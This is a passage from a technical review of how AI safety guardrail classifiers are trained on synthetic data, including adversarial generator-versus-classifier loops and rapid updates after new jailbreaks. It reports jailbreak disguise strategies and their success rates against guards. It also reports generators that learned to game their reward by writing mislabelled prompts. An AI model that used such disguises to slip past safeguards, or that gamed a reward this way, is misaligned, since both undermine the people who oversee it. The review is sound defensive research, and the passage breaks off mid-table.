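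Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 training examples for each of four tasks:

- checking whether a user has repeated a message three times, which requires a set reply
- checking whether a chatbot has revealed an employee's GPS coordinates
- checking whether an AI agent's research plan follows its instructions
- recognising health advice

The table gives accuracy, in percent, on human-curated test sets of 112 to 200 examples:

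| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B, trained on the generated data | 92 | 80 | 87 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B, trained on the generated data | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B, written instructions only | 48 | 53 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained on the generated data | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |
| GPT-5-mini, written instructions only | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |
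| GPT-4.1, written instructions only | 90 | 82 | 80 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 |

Training on the generated data raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 25 to 45 points. The 3-billion-parameter models scored lower than GPT-5-mini on three of the four tasks and lower than GPT-4.1 on two, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they consistently match or outperform larger models. With so few test examples, each of their scores has a margin of error of about 4 to 7 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

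The health results are more surprising because GPT-4.1-nano scored 16 points higher than GPT-5-mini, the model that wrote and checked all of its training data. Two GPT-5-mini judges debating a case may apply the policy more consistently than GPT-5-mini answering once.

In an ablation on an unnamed task, accuracy on the human-curated test was 85% with the debate, 58% with no check, and 53% when one model criticised and revised its own examples. A model that misjudged an example the first time may repeat the mistake when it reviews it.

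This ablation doesn't isolate the debate's effect, because removing the debate also removed the rewriting and the discarding of failed cases. Mazza and Levi didn't test a simpler check in which two judges vote separately and never discuss the case. In nearly 70% of 1,350 debates about research plans, both judges accepted the target label from the start, so discussion made no difference. When the judges disagreed, the advocate could have talked one into accepting a wrong label. A debate between copies of one model also can't correct a mistake that every copy makes.

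The evidence for dimensions is weaker. Accuracy rose as the researchers used more values of the dimensions, but the gains shrank as the number of values grew. They never trained a model on data generated without dimensions, so the experiment shows that variety helps but not that dimensions are necessary to produce it.

### What people can find

Human auditors can catch mistakes that a whole family of models shares. Tasawong and colleagues had 32 native speakers review 100 generated examples each. The reviewers judged 8.24% to be of low quality in both writing and labelling. Most of these were in Burmese, where the text sometimes mixed languages and was mislabelled as a result.

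An audit of this kind measures the error rate but corrects few of the errors, because it covers only a small part of the data. It also may not show where the errors are concentrated. In the example of 10,000 items, a random sample of 500 would contain about 25 wrong labels, giving an accuracy of 95%. Only about 100 of the 500 would be borderline, so an error rate estimated from those alone would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Auditing 400 borderline items instead would halve the margin.

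People are also least reliable on these items, as the labellers' disagreements in the story experiment showed. An audit therefore works best when the written rules are precise enough to settle most disputes. Auditing also takes time, which a developer responding to a new attack may not have.

### How much wrong labels matter

Random labeling mistakes do little damage. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) flipped labels in a guardrail's training data. For a model with 395 million parameters, each additional 10% of flipped labels lowered F1 by 0.81 points, and F1 was still 80.56% when 30% of the labels were wrong. A smaller model of a different design lost 1.55 points for each additional 10%.

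The classifier can tolerate this because the flipped labels are spread evenly, so about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar messages are still correct. A generator's mistakes are more likely to cluster. Suppose 400 of the 500 wrong labels in the earlier example fall on 600 similar borderline items. Two thirds of the labels in that group are then wrong, and the classifier learns the opposite of the intended rule.

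Clustered label errors might help explain why Mazza and Levi's model did so badly without the debate. If the 1,350 debates about research plans produced the planned 1,000 examples, the judges rejected about 26% of the versions they saw. If a similar share of unchecked labels were wrong and the errors were random, the flipping experiment suggests the model would lose only a few points, not 27. However, the two experiments used different tasks and models, and Mazza and Levi trained on only 1,000 examples.

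Some developers look for wrong labels by training a classifier and finding the examples it still gets wrong. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method developed at Apple. It changes the training loss so that suspicious examples form a separate group with high losses, and then removes that group. F1 rose on all four test sets, for example from 49.2% to 58.9% on ToxicChat. But the area under the precision-recall curve fell slightly on ToxicChat and on OpenAI's moderation data, so F1 probably rose on those two sets because the classifier became better suited to its threshold, rather than better at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones.

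A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the example is hard, and removing hard examples can cancel out the benefit of removing mislabeled ones. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested this outside AI safety, on a model that predicts which apps Google will remove from its store. Removing suspected wrong labels never improved the model's AUC. The paper attributes this partly to the removal of difficult cases that helped define the decision boundary. The test labels also had the same kinds of error as the training labels, so the test could have counted some real improvements as mistakes.

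Classifying each example several times is a rough way to separate wrong labels from hard examples. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a guardrail classified each prompt in WildGuard's training data four times and matched the label every time for 85% of them. The researchers treated prompts with two or three matches as difficult and added extra copies of them to further training. Prompts with one match or none are more likely to have wrong labels, though some may be very hard.

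Developers can also allow labels other than "safe" and "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes adding a "controversial" label, which users can treat as unsafe in a strict mode or safe in a loose one. On most test sets, the better of the two modes scored higher than a version without the extra label. This comparison favours the new label because it allows two attempts at each test set, but it also reflects a real difference in what the datasets label as harmful.

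### Removing near-duplicates

Generators also tend to produce near-copies of the same example, and if that example is wrongly labelled, the copies can form the clusters of errors that do the most damage. Near-copies can also inflate test results. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests were nearly identical to another request in the set. Even a proper split of AdvBench in the BAND workshop paper could therefore have left close copies of test requests in the training data.

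*CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes software for preparing training data, covers three common ways to find duplicates. Exact matching finds only identical texts. MinHash estimates how many short sequences of characters two texts share, so it also finds lightly edited copies. Embeddings represent each text as a list of numbers and can find texts with similar meanings but different wording.

Removing duplicates regardless of label could break up the most useful pairs. If a harmful and a harmless message differ by one word, MinHash may treat them as copies and remove one. Li and colleagues avoid this by deduplicating risky and harmless examples separately.

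None of these methods is designed to detect a repeated style. Tasawong and colleagues note that in generated safety data, harmless examples are often questions while harmful ones are commands. They trained a simple classifier based only on which words a text contains, and removed the examples it could label confidently. This reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language and left fewer examples that the classifier they were building could label by vocabulary alone.

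There is little evidence on how much duplicates affect a trained safety classifier. *Primus* (2025) tested a related case, a language model trained on cybersecurity text. Removing duplicates cut the text from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. The model trained on the remaining text did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on an equally large sample that still had duplicates. But about four fifths of the original text was duplicated, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a dataset with less repetition.

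## Generators trained to find a classifier's mistakes

In a closed loop, developers reward the generator for examples that the classifier gets wrong, retrain the classifier on those examples, and then train the generator against the new classifier. This automates the rounds in which crowdworkers attacked a classifier and researchers retrained it. Because the loop keeps producing hard examples as the classifier improves, it brings training closer to the worst-case objective. Most of the generators described so far don't learn from the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic's automated red teaming did build on successful attacks, but it added them to a language model's prompts without training the model.

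The main weakness is the reward. Software can easily check whether the classifier's output matches an example's label, but a mismatch may mean the label is wrong rather than the classifier.

### One step of the two-player game

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the generator and the classifier as opponents in a game. The work first appeared in February 2025 under the name of its classifier, DuoGuard. The researchers wanted more training data in languages other than English because labelled examples in those languages are scarce.

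The generator takes a seed with label y and writes a new prompt x̃ in a chosen language, which should have the same label. The classifier's loss on the new prompt is:

L = −log p(y | x̃)

Here p(y | x̃) is the probability the classifier gives to the seed's label. The classifier is trained to minimise the average of this loss, while the generator receives the same loss as its reward.

Suppose the generator writes prompts A and B from one harmful seed, and the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. The losses are −log 0.3 = 1.20 and −log 0.9 = 0.11, so the generator should prefer A. The framework converts the difference into a probability of preference:

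P(A preferred to B) = σ(1.20 − 0.11) = 0.75, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The researchers then train the generator by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes prompts like A more likely relative to prompts like B. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the generator close to its original version.

In practice, Deng and colleagues simplify the preference by pairing a prompt that fooled the classifier with one that didn't, regardless of the exact losses. In each round, the generator writes eight prompts per seed. The researchers add those that fool the classifier to its training data, retrain it from scratch, and train the generator on the pairs. The generator has 8 billion parameters and the main classifier has 0.5 billion. The generator's developers removed its usual refusals. Each round takes about 48 hours to write the prompts, 16 to train the generator and 10 to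 train the classifier.

### What the convergence proof assumes

The complete game has this objective:

min over classifiers, max over generators: E[ −log p(y | x̃) ] − β · KL(generator ‖ original generator)

The KL term measures how far the generator has moved from its original version. Deng and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. They also prove that, if β is large enough, the updates converge to that equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update.

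The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible texts, that the classifier gives every label a probability of at least γ, and that the generator produces every text with an overall probability of at least α. It also assumes that each player finds its exact best response at every turn, which a neural network trained for a few hours doesn't do.

The condition on β is even harder to satisfy. The generator's best response multiplies each text's original probability by p(y | x̃)^(−1/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the prompts above, this favours A over B by a factor of 3^(1/β):

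| β | Factor by which A gains on B |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 5 × 10^47 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.01 |

The proof guarantees convergence only if

4 / (δ · β · γ^(1 + 1/β) · α) < 1

where δ is a lower bound on the rescaling term. With N possible texts, α can't exceed 1/N, and with two labels, γ can't exceed 1/2. Even with the most favourable δ, β must therefore be greater than 8N. For just 1,000 possible texts, that means a β above 8,000, at which the generator would hardly change. The experiments used a β of 0.01. Training may still converge with a small β, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

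An equilibrium also doesn't make the labels correct. The classifier's best response is to give each text a probability of being harmful equal to the share of its copies that came from harmful seeds. If 30 of a text's 40 copies came from harmful seeds, that probability is 0.75, even if the text is harmless. The paper describes the equilibrium as one in which the guardrail does its best to detect all possible harmful inputs. This is true only for inputs the generator writes, and only if their seeds' labels are still correct for them.

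### Results in four languages

DuoGuard's average F1 over six test collections was 74.9% in English and between 71.9% and 73.9% in French, German and Spanish. The table compares it with Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Test collection | Llama Guard 3, English | DuoGuard, English | Llama Guard 3, German | DuoGuard, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 88.4 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
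| OpenAI Moderation | 79.0 | 70.8 | 78.5 | 65.9 |
| ToxicChat | 54.0 | 70.1 | 48.0 | 61.4 |
| BeaverTails | 70.1 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| RTP-LX | 48.5 | 91.7 | 50.2 | 87.3 |
| XSafety | 40.5 | 48.5 | 37.8 | 60.4 |
| Average | 63.4 | 74.9 | 61.3 | 71.9 |

This is a strong result for such a small classifier, but much of the lead comes from RTP-LX. Without it, the English lead shrinks from 11.5 points to about 5. The seed data also included the training portions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, so DuoGuard had an advantage on those two tests. Llama Guard 3 did better than DuoGuard on XSTest and OpenAI's data in both languages.

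Deng and colleagues cite false alarms as a reason for their work, but they report only F1, so readers can't tell whether false alarms fell. They also don't test on held-out attacks.

In the paper's ablation, a classifier trained only on the seeds had an average F1 of 63.3%. Adding everything generated in the first round raised it to 64.1%, while adding only the filtered prompts that had fooled the classifier raised it to 70.8%.

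But the generator had not yet been trained when it wrote those prompts, since the paper's algorithm first updates it at the end of the first round. The gain of 7.5 points therefore came from selecting the classifier's mistakes, not from training the generator to find them. Some of the gain may also reflect the mix of languages, since English made up 81% of the seeds but only 13% of the prompts selected in the first round. A second round improved the classifier further, especially in Spanish and German, but the researchers didn't compare it with a second round that used an untrained generator.

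The selected data targeted the mistakes of the 0.5-billion-parameter classifier, but larger classifiers were also trained on it. Those with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters scored 75.7% and 76.2% in English. The paper doesn't give their scores after training on the seeds alone, so it is unclear how much the generated data contributed.

### When a wrong label earns the highest reward

Suppose a developer asks the generator for a harmless prompt and it writes a harmful one. A good classifier gives "harmless" a probability of only 0.05. The generator's reward is the classifier's loss against the intended label, −log 0.05 = 3.00. That is two and a half times its reward for prompt A, which exposed a real mistake. If the classifier improves and the probability drops to 0.01, the reward rises to 4.61. Real mistakes also become rarer as the classifier improves, so the reward increasingly favors mislabeled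 prompts. Training the classifier on these prompts teaches it to accept harmful requests.

Ilin and colleagues ran into this problem with their 300-million-parameter classifier. Their first method didn't use reinforcement learning. After training the classifier, they measured its loss on each training example and removed the 20% with the highest losses, because these examples were likely to include errors. From the rest, they kept those with above-average loss, which they considered hard but learnable. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on these, used it to write 10,000 new prompts, and trained the classifier further on those prompts.

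They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the reward. Their method, GRPO, compares each reward r with the others in its batch:

R = (r − mean of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

In a batch containing only prompts A and B, A would get +1 and B would get −1. GRPO also penalises the generator for differing too much from its previous version.

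The table shows the classifier's results on ToxicChat, in percent. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR):

| Training data | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| With prompts from the fine-tuned generator | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| With prompts after reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| With prompts after a second round of it | 47.0 | 69.4 |

Reinforcement learning did not improve either score, and the second round clearly lowered both. The researchers read the generated prompts and found that the generator had learned to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. One supposedly safe prompt was a request for a way to manipulate people into believing that something was happening. Another was "Can you show me how to do it myself?", which nobody can label without knowing what "it" is.

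This generator could easily produce wrong labels because it had no seed to follow. It was simply told to write a safe or an unsafe prompt, and the label was correct only if it did so. Ilin and colleagues describe checking labels with several language models elsewhere in their work, but they don't report checking these prompts this way.

Fine-tuning the generator without reinforcement learning worked better. F1 rose by 2 points on OpenAI's data, 3 on WildGuard's and 3.5 on HarmBench. The HarmBench scores imply that the share of missed prompts fell from about 28% to 22%. On ToxicChat, F1 fell by 11 points while AUPR rose, so the classifier probably became better at ranking prompts, but its threshold became less suitable. The paper doesn't report false-positive rates or results on held-out attacks.

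A generator can also stop producing meaningful text. Ilin and colleagues saw this happen quickly when the rewards were too similar under PPO and REINFORCE, two reinforcement-learning methods that constrained the generator less in these experiments. The generator wrote repetitive code comments, rows of symbols and long strings of the word "and". Limiting how much the generator can change helps prevent this, but it doesn't rule out fluent prompts with the wrong label. The classifier also needed at least three passes through its training data before the loop began. Otherwise, the generator found trivial examples that led the classifier to overfit.

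Deng and colleagues try to avoid rewarding their generator for prompts with wrong labels. The original version of the generator rates each new prompt from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). They keep prompts from harmless seeds only if the rating is at most 2, and prompts from harmful seeds only if it is at least 3. A prompt that fools the classifier but has a rating outside these limits is never the preferred one in a pair, though it can be the rejected one. They also discard refusals and any prompt whose length differs from its seed's by more than 200 characters.

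This check relies on the model that the generator started from, so the two may make the same mistakes. The generator is also instructed to write harmful and harmless prompts that are "open to interpretation", which makes disputed labels more likely. The paper reports no human audit.

One of its examples shows how hard it can be to tell a useful mistake from an incoherent one. The seed is a crude English insult. The German version selected for training is a garbled remark about stink bugs, while the rejected version is a fluent insult about arrogant idiots. Deng and colleagues see the garbled version as good preparation for messy real messages, but it may have fooled the classifier because it is barely an insult.

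### Disguising harmless prompts too

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker that improves without changing its language model's parameters. A program keeps a growing collection of strategies for disguising prompts and learns from the guard's verdicts which ones to combine. The guard starts as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and trains for 20 rounds on new disguised prompts.

Each round uses 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts, each in its original wording and in disguise. Harmful prompts make up 10% of both the original and the disguised sets, so the guard can't infer the label from the presence of a disguise. The attacker tries up to 20 disguises per prompt and stops as soon as the guard makes a mistake. If none works, the last attempt still goes into the pool of training candidates. The loss weights the disguised and original versions equally, which helps the guard keep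 its performance on undisguised prompts.

To catch wrong labels, a separate language model compares each disguised prompt with its original and drops the disguised one if the task or the correct label has changed. Wrong labels should be easier to catch this way than by judging a prompt alone. The checker, Gemma 4, comes from a different developer than the Mistral model that writes the disguises, so the two models may share fewer mistakes than a generator and its own earlier version. Qi and colleagues don't report how many prompts the check removed or whether people reviewed the rest.

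The guard's average recall on nine collections of harmful prompts was 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for the Qwen3Guard model it started from. About two fifths of the improvement came from one collection, S-Eval, where recall rose from 52.0% to 90.0%. The guard flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in six collections of ordinary questions.

Harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones are a harder test. DARWIN's guard flagged 2.4% of them in XSTest and 20% in JailbreakBench, while YuFeng-XGuard, the strongest competitor by average recall, flagged 6% and 41%. Since DARWIN's guard had both higher average recall and fewer false alarms, a different threshold alone wouldn't explain its lead.

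An ablation shows how much the harmless training data contributed. PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical tasks:

| Training | JailbreakBench, harmless prompts flagged (%) | PIQA, harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 20.0 | 1.2 |
| Harmless prompts not disguised | 41.0 | 18.5 |
| No harmless prompts | 75.0 | 41.8 |

Recall on harmful prompts rose in both reduced versions, so a developer who measured only recall would have chosen a much worse guard. Karne's experiment with indirect wording gave a similar result when only the harmful prompts were rewritten.

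Qi and colleagues also tested whether the loop itself helps, by training other guards with the same budget and number of examples:

| Source of the training attacks | Average recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset from the final attacker, with 200 strategies | 89.6 |
| New attacks on the current guard, from a fixed set of 100 strategies | 90.3 |
| New attacks on the current guard, from a fixed set of 200 strategies | 92.5 |
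| Growing set of strategies that does not adapt to the guard | 91.7 |
| Complete loop | 95.0 |

With 200 strategies, attacking the current guard instead of using a fixed dataset raised recall by 2.9 points, and the complete loop added another 2.5. This is better evidence for a closed loop than DuoGuard's ablation. But Qi and colleagues specify only one random seed for training, and this comparison doesn't include false alarms, so some of the gains could come from chance or from the guard flagging more often.

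The researchers held out whole families of disguises from both the attacker's development and the guard's training. They then applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The guard labelled 54% of the resulting prompts harmless when the attacker had 50 strategies, and 26% when it had 200. The final figure was 38% without adaptation to the guard, and 49% when the attacker's collection stayed at 50 strategies.

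The training therefore helped the classifier detect unfamiliar disguises, although it still missed about a quarter of these prompts. The prompts were also fixed in advance. When DARWIN's attacker could adapt, with up to 60 tries per request, it got 99.7% of HarmBench requests past the original Qwen3Guard, even though that guard caught 98.2% of HarmBench prompts in the ordinary recall test.

Training against one automated attacker also doesn't guarantee protection from another. Two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, had trained chatbots against their own attackers. DARWIN's attacker succeeded against those chatbots on 92% to 100% of requests.

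### Rewarding realism instead of mistakes

A discriminator can also judge something other than harm. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes guardrails for two applications at JPMorgan Chase. One detects attempts to override the instructions of a search engine for financial reports (prompt injection), and the other detects off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot. The researchers had many harmless queries from real users but few that broke the rules.

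The generator is a language model that is given some real queries and a written definition of the rule, and asked to write queries that break the rule. The discriminator, another language model, receives one real query and one generated query, decides which is real, and explains why. An optimiser then uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions so that its queries look more realistic. The guardrail that will use the data is not part of this loop, so the generator is not rewarded for fooling it.

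All the harmless queries in the training data are real and all the harmful ones are generated, so a classifier could separate them by recognising generated text, much as Fomin's probes could label prompts by recognising their source datasets. Making the generated queries more realistic makes this shortcut less useful.

The same arrangement can mislead the discriminator, which can identify the generated query by looking for harm. When Lakara and colleagues let the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's instructions as well, the first revision described real queries as safe and synthetic ones as harmful. The discriminator's explanations could then have pushed the generator towards harmless queries, so the researchers kept the discriminator's instructions fixed.

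This may not remove the problem. All the real examples are harmless, so a generated query that fails to break the rule may look especially real, and it would still enter the data as "harmful". The paper doesn't describe a separate check that the generated queries break the rule.

The researchers tested the trained guardrails only on real queries labelled by people, which prevents the classifier from gaining anything by recognising generated text. The table compares data from the full loop with data from a single pass through the generator, in percent:

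| Guardrail | Data | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Single pass | 86 | 92 |
| Prompt injection | Full loop | 92 | 95 |
| Off-topic questions | Single pass | 45 | 73 |
| Off-topic questions | Full loop | 66 | 76 |

The off-topic test had 154 acceptable queries and 46 off-topic ones. A program that accepted every query would have 77% accuracy, slightly higher than the trained guardrail's, but a macro F1 of only 44%. Judging by its accuracy and macro F1, the guardrail missed about half of the off-topic queries and wrongly flagged roughly 15% of the acceptable ones. The prompt-injection guardrail did much better, but Lakara and colleagues tested neither guardrail on held-out kinds of attack.

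### Remembering earlier attacks

A classifier trained only on the latest attacks may lose its ability to detect earlier ones. The generator could then return to an old attack, and this cycle could repeat without making the classifier more robust overall.

Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping all earlier training data and retraining the classifier from scratch each round. But the training set keeps growing, and wrong labels from early rounds stay in it. They didn't test later classifiers against earlier generators, so they don't show directly whether the classifier forgets.

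Ilin and colleagues continue training the existing classifier on the 10,000 new prompts and don't mention mixing the original data back in. Forgetting might therefore have contributed, along with the wrong labels, to the decline on ToxicChat.

DARWIN also trains its guard from the previous version, but Qi and colleagues tested it for forgetting. They saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages and ran every attacker against every guard. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better than earlier guards did, so the guard retained what it had gained. The attacker keeps effective old strategies in its collection, so they can reappear in later training. Newer attackers could still defeat older guards. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the guard saved when the collection had 50.

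## Updating a deployed classifier from a few new attacks

Once a classifier is in use, people find attacks that its training data did not cover. The developers may have only a handful of examples of a new attack, too few to train on directly, so they have language models write many more like them. This differs from training generators with a reward to find any mistake the classifier makes, because the developers already know the mistake and need enough data to correct it.

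### Many variants of one attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on six published jailbreak strategies. They showed a language model one successful attack from each strategy and had it summarise how the attack worked, then write about 1,000 similar attacks for other harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

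The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on unseen variants of those strategies. The variants changed only details such as the encoding, so they were probably easier to catch than entirely new strategies. The observed and test attacks used different harmful requests, but all the requests came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates.

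Across the two tests, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded when the researchers used 1,000 generated attacks per strategy, compared with 12% when they filled the training data with copies of the observed attacks instead. Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but the classifier had trained on prompts from the same source.

Some of the generated attacks had lost their harmful content. For example, one asked how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. Peng and colleagues don't describe removing such prompts from the training data, where they would be labeled "harmful".

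Rapid response has since moved into production, and Anthropic listed it among its deployment safeguards in 2025. When Anthropic introduced those safeguards, it wrote that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and that it would need to improve its systems quickly.

### How Sangfor defines a new threat

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system in much more detail. The system, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), updates a classifier at the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies. The classifier has 1.7 billion parameters and reads single requests or single exchanges, mostly in Chinese and English. Sangfor trained the first version in the study on about 200,000 records and deployed it on 30 March 2026.

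SESG handles two kinds of threat. The first is a new form, where a familiar harmful request is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Sangfor's security staff collect these from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, research papers and online forums. The second is a new topic, where the wording is ordinary but the classifier never learned that the content was harmful. Customers report most of these, such as when a bank notices that the classifier allows requests for help with gambling.

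A program also searches live traffic for new topics. It measures the average distance from each conversation's embedding to those of the ten nearest training examples, and keeps the conversation if this distance is greater than the same measure for 99% of the training examples. Even if all the traffic resembled the training data, the program would keep about 1% of it, or 10,000 conversations in a million. It therefore groups similar conversations and sends a group to the staff only if it has at least 30 members. Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats the program found.

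The staff then confirm that the threat is real, collect at least 30 examples and write a description of what counts as harmful. For gambling, a text counts as harmful if it helps or encourages someone to gamble, but not if it only mentions gambling.

### From 30 examples to 4,000

For a new form of disguise, a language model infers rewriting rules from the examples, such as changing modern wording to an older register for classical Chinese. The model applies random combinations of these rules to seed requests from a pool of over 50,000 harmful and over 50,000 harmless ones, and each rewritten request keeps its seed's label. Because the seeds cover ten categories of harm, the training data can include the disguise on many subjects even if all 30 examples concern only one.

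The researchers use one of the classical Chinese rules sparingly because overusing it can remove the harmful intent. They also discard any rewritten request that could pass for a discussion of history or literature.

A new topic has no suitable seeds, so language models imitate the examples directly. They also write adversarial benign examples on the same subject. For example, if a harmful message gives dangerous advice about a gas leak, its harmless counterpart gives correct advice in the same tone.

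Each round yields about 4,000 samples, half harmful and half harmless. Three language models from different companies write them, partly because a single model refuses too many of the requests.

### Checking the samples

The first check covers each sample separately. A program verifies the format, and a language model judges whether the label is correct. The model follows instructions based on the staff's description of the threat, with one version for samples labelled harmful and another for those labelled harmless. This is simpler than a debate between models but gives the judge more specific rules than a general question about harm would.

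The second check applies to the whole batch. For a new form, the samples must cover all ten categories of harm, and 20% to 30% of the harmless samples must be adversarial. For a new topic, all the harmless samples must be adversarial. If a sample or batch fails, the generator repairs or supplements it.

In the third step, the deployed classifier labels every remaining sample eight times. A sample is "hard" if the classifier gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 80% or less, and "easy" otherwise. SESG keeps all the hard samples and only some of the easy ones. For each label y, the number it keeps is:

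H_y + min(r_y · H_y, E_y)

H_y and E_y are the numbers of hard and easy samples with that label. The rate r_y is 0.5 for the label the classifier handles better and 0.25 for the other. The reported totals fit the formula but not one caption in the paper, which describes these rates as fractions of the easy samples.

The totals for the gambling round imply these numbers:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
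| Hard, all kept | 1,520 | 560 |
| Easy, kept | 0.25 × 1,520 = 380 | 0.5 × 560 = 280 |
| Total kept | 1,900 | 840 |

The deployed classifier had missed many gambling requests, so 73% of the hard samples are harmful. Adding easy samples lowers that share only to 69% in the final set, so training still concentrates on the label that the classifier got wrong. The easy samples also help the classifier keep what it already does well.

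This step also tends to concentrate wrong labels. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 samples, or 2%, have wrong labels that the first check missed, and the deployed classifier classifies them correctly. Its answers then conflict with the labels, so all 80 count as hard and make up 2.9% of the final 2,740 samples. Rewarding a generator for the classifier's mistakes has the same weakness. Ming and colleagues don't report a human audit of the generated labels or how many samples failed the checks.

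### Training and release

SESG trains a new classifier from the base language model on all the data kept so far. It releases the new version if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates new data. Otherwise, it trains the classifier further with reinforcement learning that penalises misses more than false alarms. After a second failure, people take over.

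Two of the six rounds in the paper needed the extra stage. It raised F1 from 92.7% to 96.7% on classical Chinese and from 93.5% to 98.4% on role-play.

### Results on six threats

Ming and colleagues compared SESG with eight static guardrails, which their developers don't update for new threats, and with one adaptive system. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that is updated when it receives an unusual message. The system measures how far the message's internal representation is from those of ordinary safe and unsafe training messages. If the distance is large, the system uses a method called LoRA to train a small set of added parameters on the message.

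The table gives F1 in percent. The first three threats are new forms and the last three are new topics:

| Threat | First version | After its own round | After all six rounds | Best static guardrail | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |
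| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

The improvement over the first version is large, but the comparison with other guardrails is biased towards SESG, because Sangfor's staff decided what counted as harmful and SESG's training data followed their definitions. A guardrail that was not designed to flag false claims about which country a city belongs to will score badly on them, even if it does its intended task well.

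The scores are also above 95% partly because a round finished only once they passed that threshold. SESG apparently used the same test sets to decide whether to release a version, since the paper reports the scores that cleared the threshold as its results.

The test messages come mainly from real traffic. The researchers excluded the examples given to the generator from the test sets, so none of the test messages were in the training data. But the generated data imitates messages from much the same sources, so the classifier is being tested on familiar threats. The staff also selected harmful messages that the classifier had missed and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged, which probably makes earlier versions look worse than they were on ordinary traffic. The test set for dangerous safety advice is small, with 128 harmful and 56 harmless messages.

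Three other test sets reproduce published attacks that use the same kinds of disguise. Like AdvBench, they contain no harmless messages, so they measure only misses. Between the first and last versions, the share of missed attacks fell from about 40% to 11% for classical Chinese, from 30% to 6% for role-play, and from 44% to 14% for mathematical notation. This is better evidence that the classifier learned the disguises and not just the habits of Sangfor's users. However, AdaptiveGuard did better on the role-play attacks, missing about 2%.

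### Why AdaptiveGuard missed two topics

AdaptiveGuard scored badly on false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice because its detector never flagged them. The messages looked like ordinary text, so nothing triggered an update. For the other four threats, the detector flagged 20% to 60% of the generated samples, and Ming and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard on the entire batch.

They didn't do this for the two topics it missed. Unlike AdaptiveGuard, SESG had a person to confirm that these topics were harmful. Giving AdaptiveGuard the same data would show how much of the gap comes from the human confirmation and how much from the training method.

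In their own tests, Yang and colleagues detected unfamiliar jailbreaks with an F1 of 96.1%. Many of these jailbreaks used codes or program-like text, which are easy to tell apart from the short, plain messages in the comparison set. All the messages used for updates were harmful, so the tests don't show what would happen if the detector flagged harmless code or a harmless message in a rare language.

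*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that adapts to new attacks without retraining. It automatically adds newly published jailbreaks to its reference databases at a chosen interval, such as every week or month. Unpublished attacks would have to enter through the system's own feedback.

### Reversing the rebalancing

Ming and colleagues tested the rebalancing rule on two threats where the first classifier made opposite mistakes. It missed 57% of harmful gambling messages, but wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play. The table shows the results of keeping different parts of each batch, in percent:

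| Samples kept | Gambling, caught | Gambling, false positives | Role-play, caught | Role-play, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
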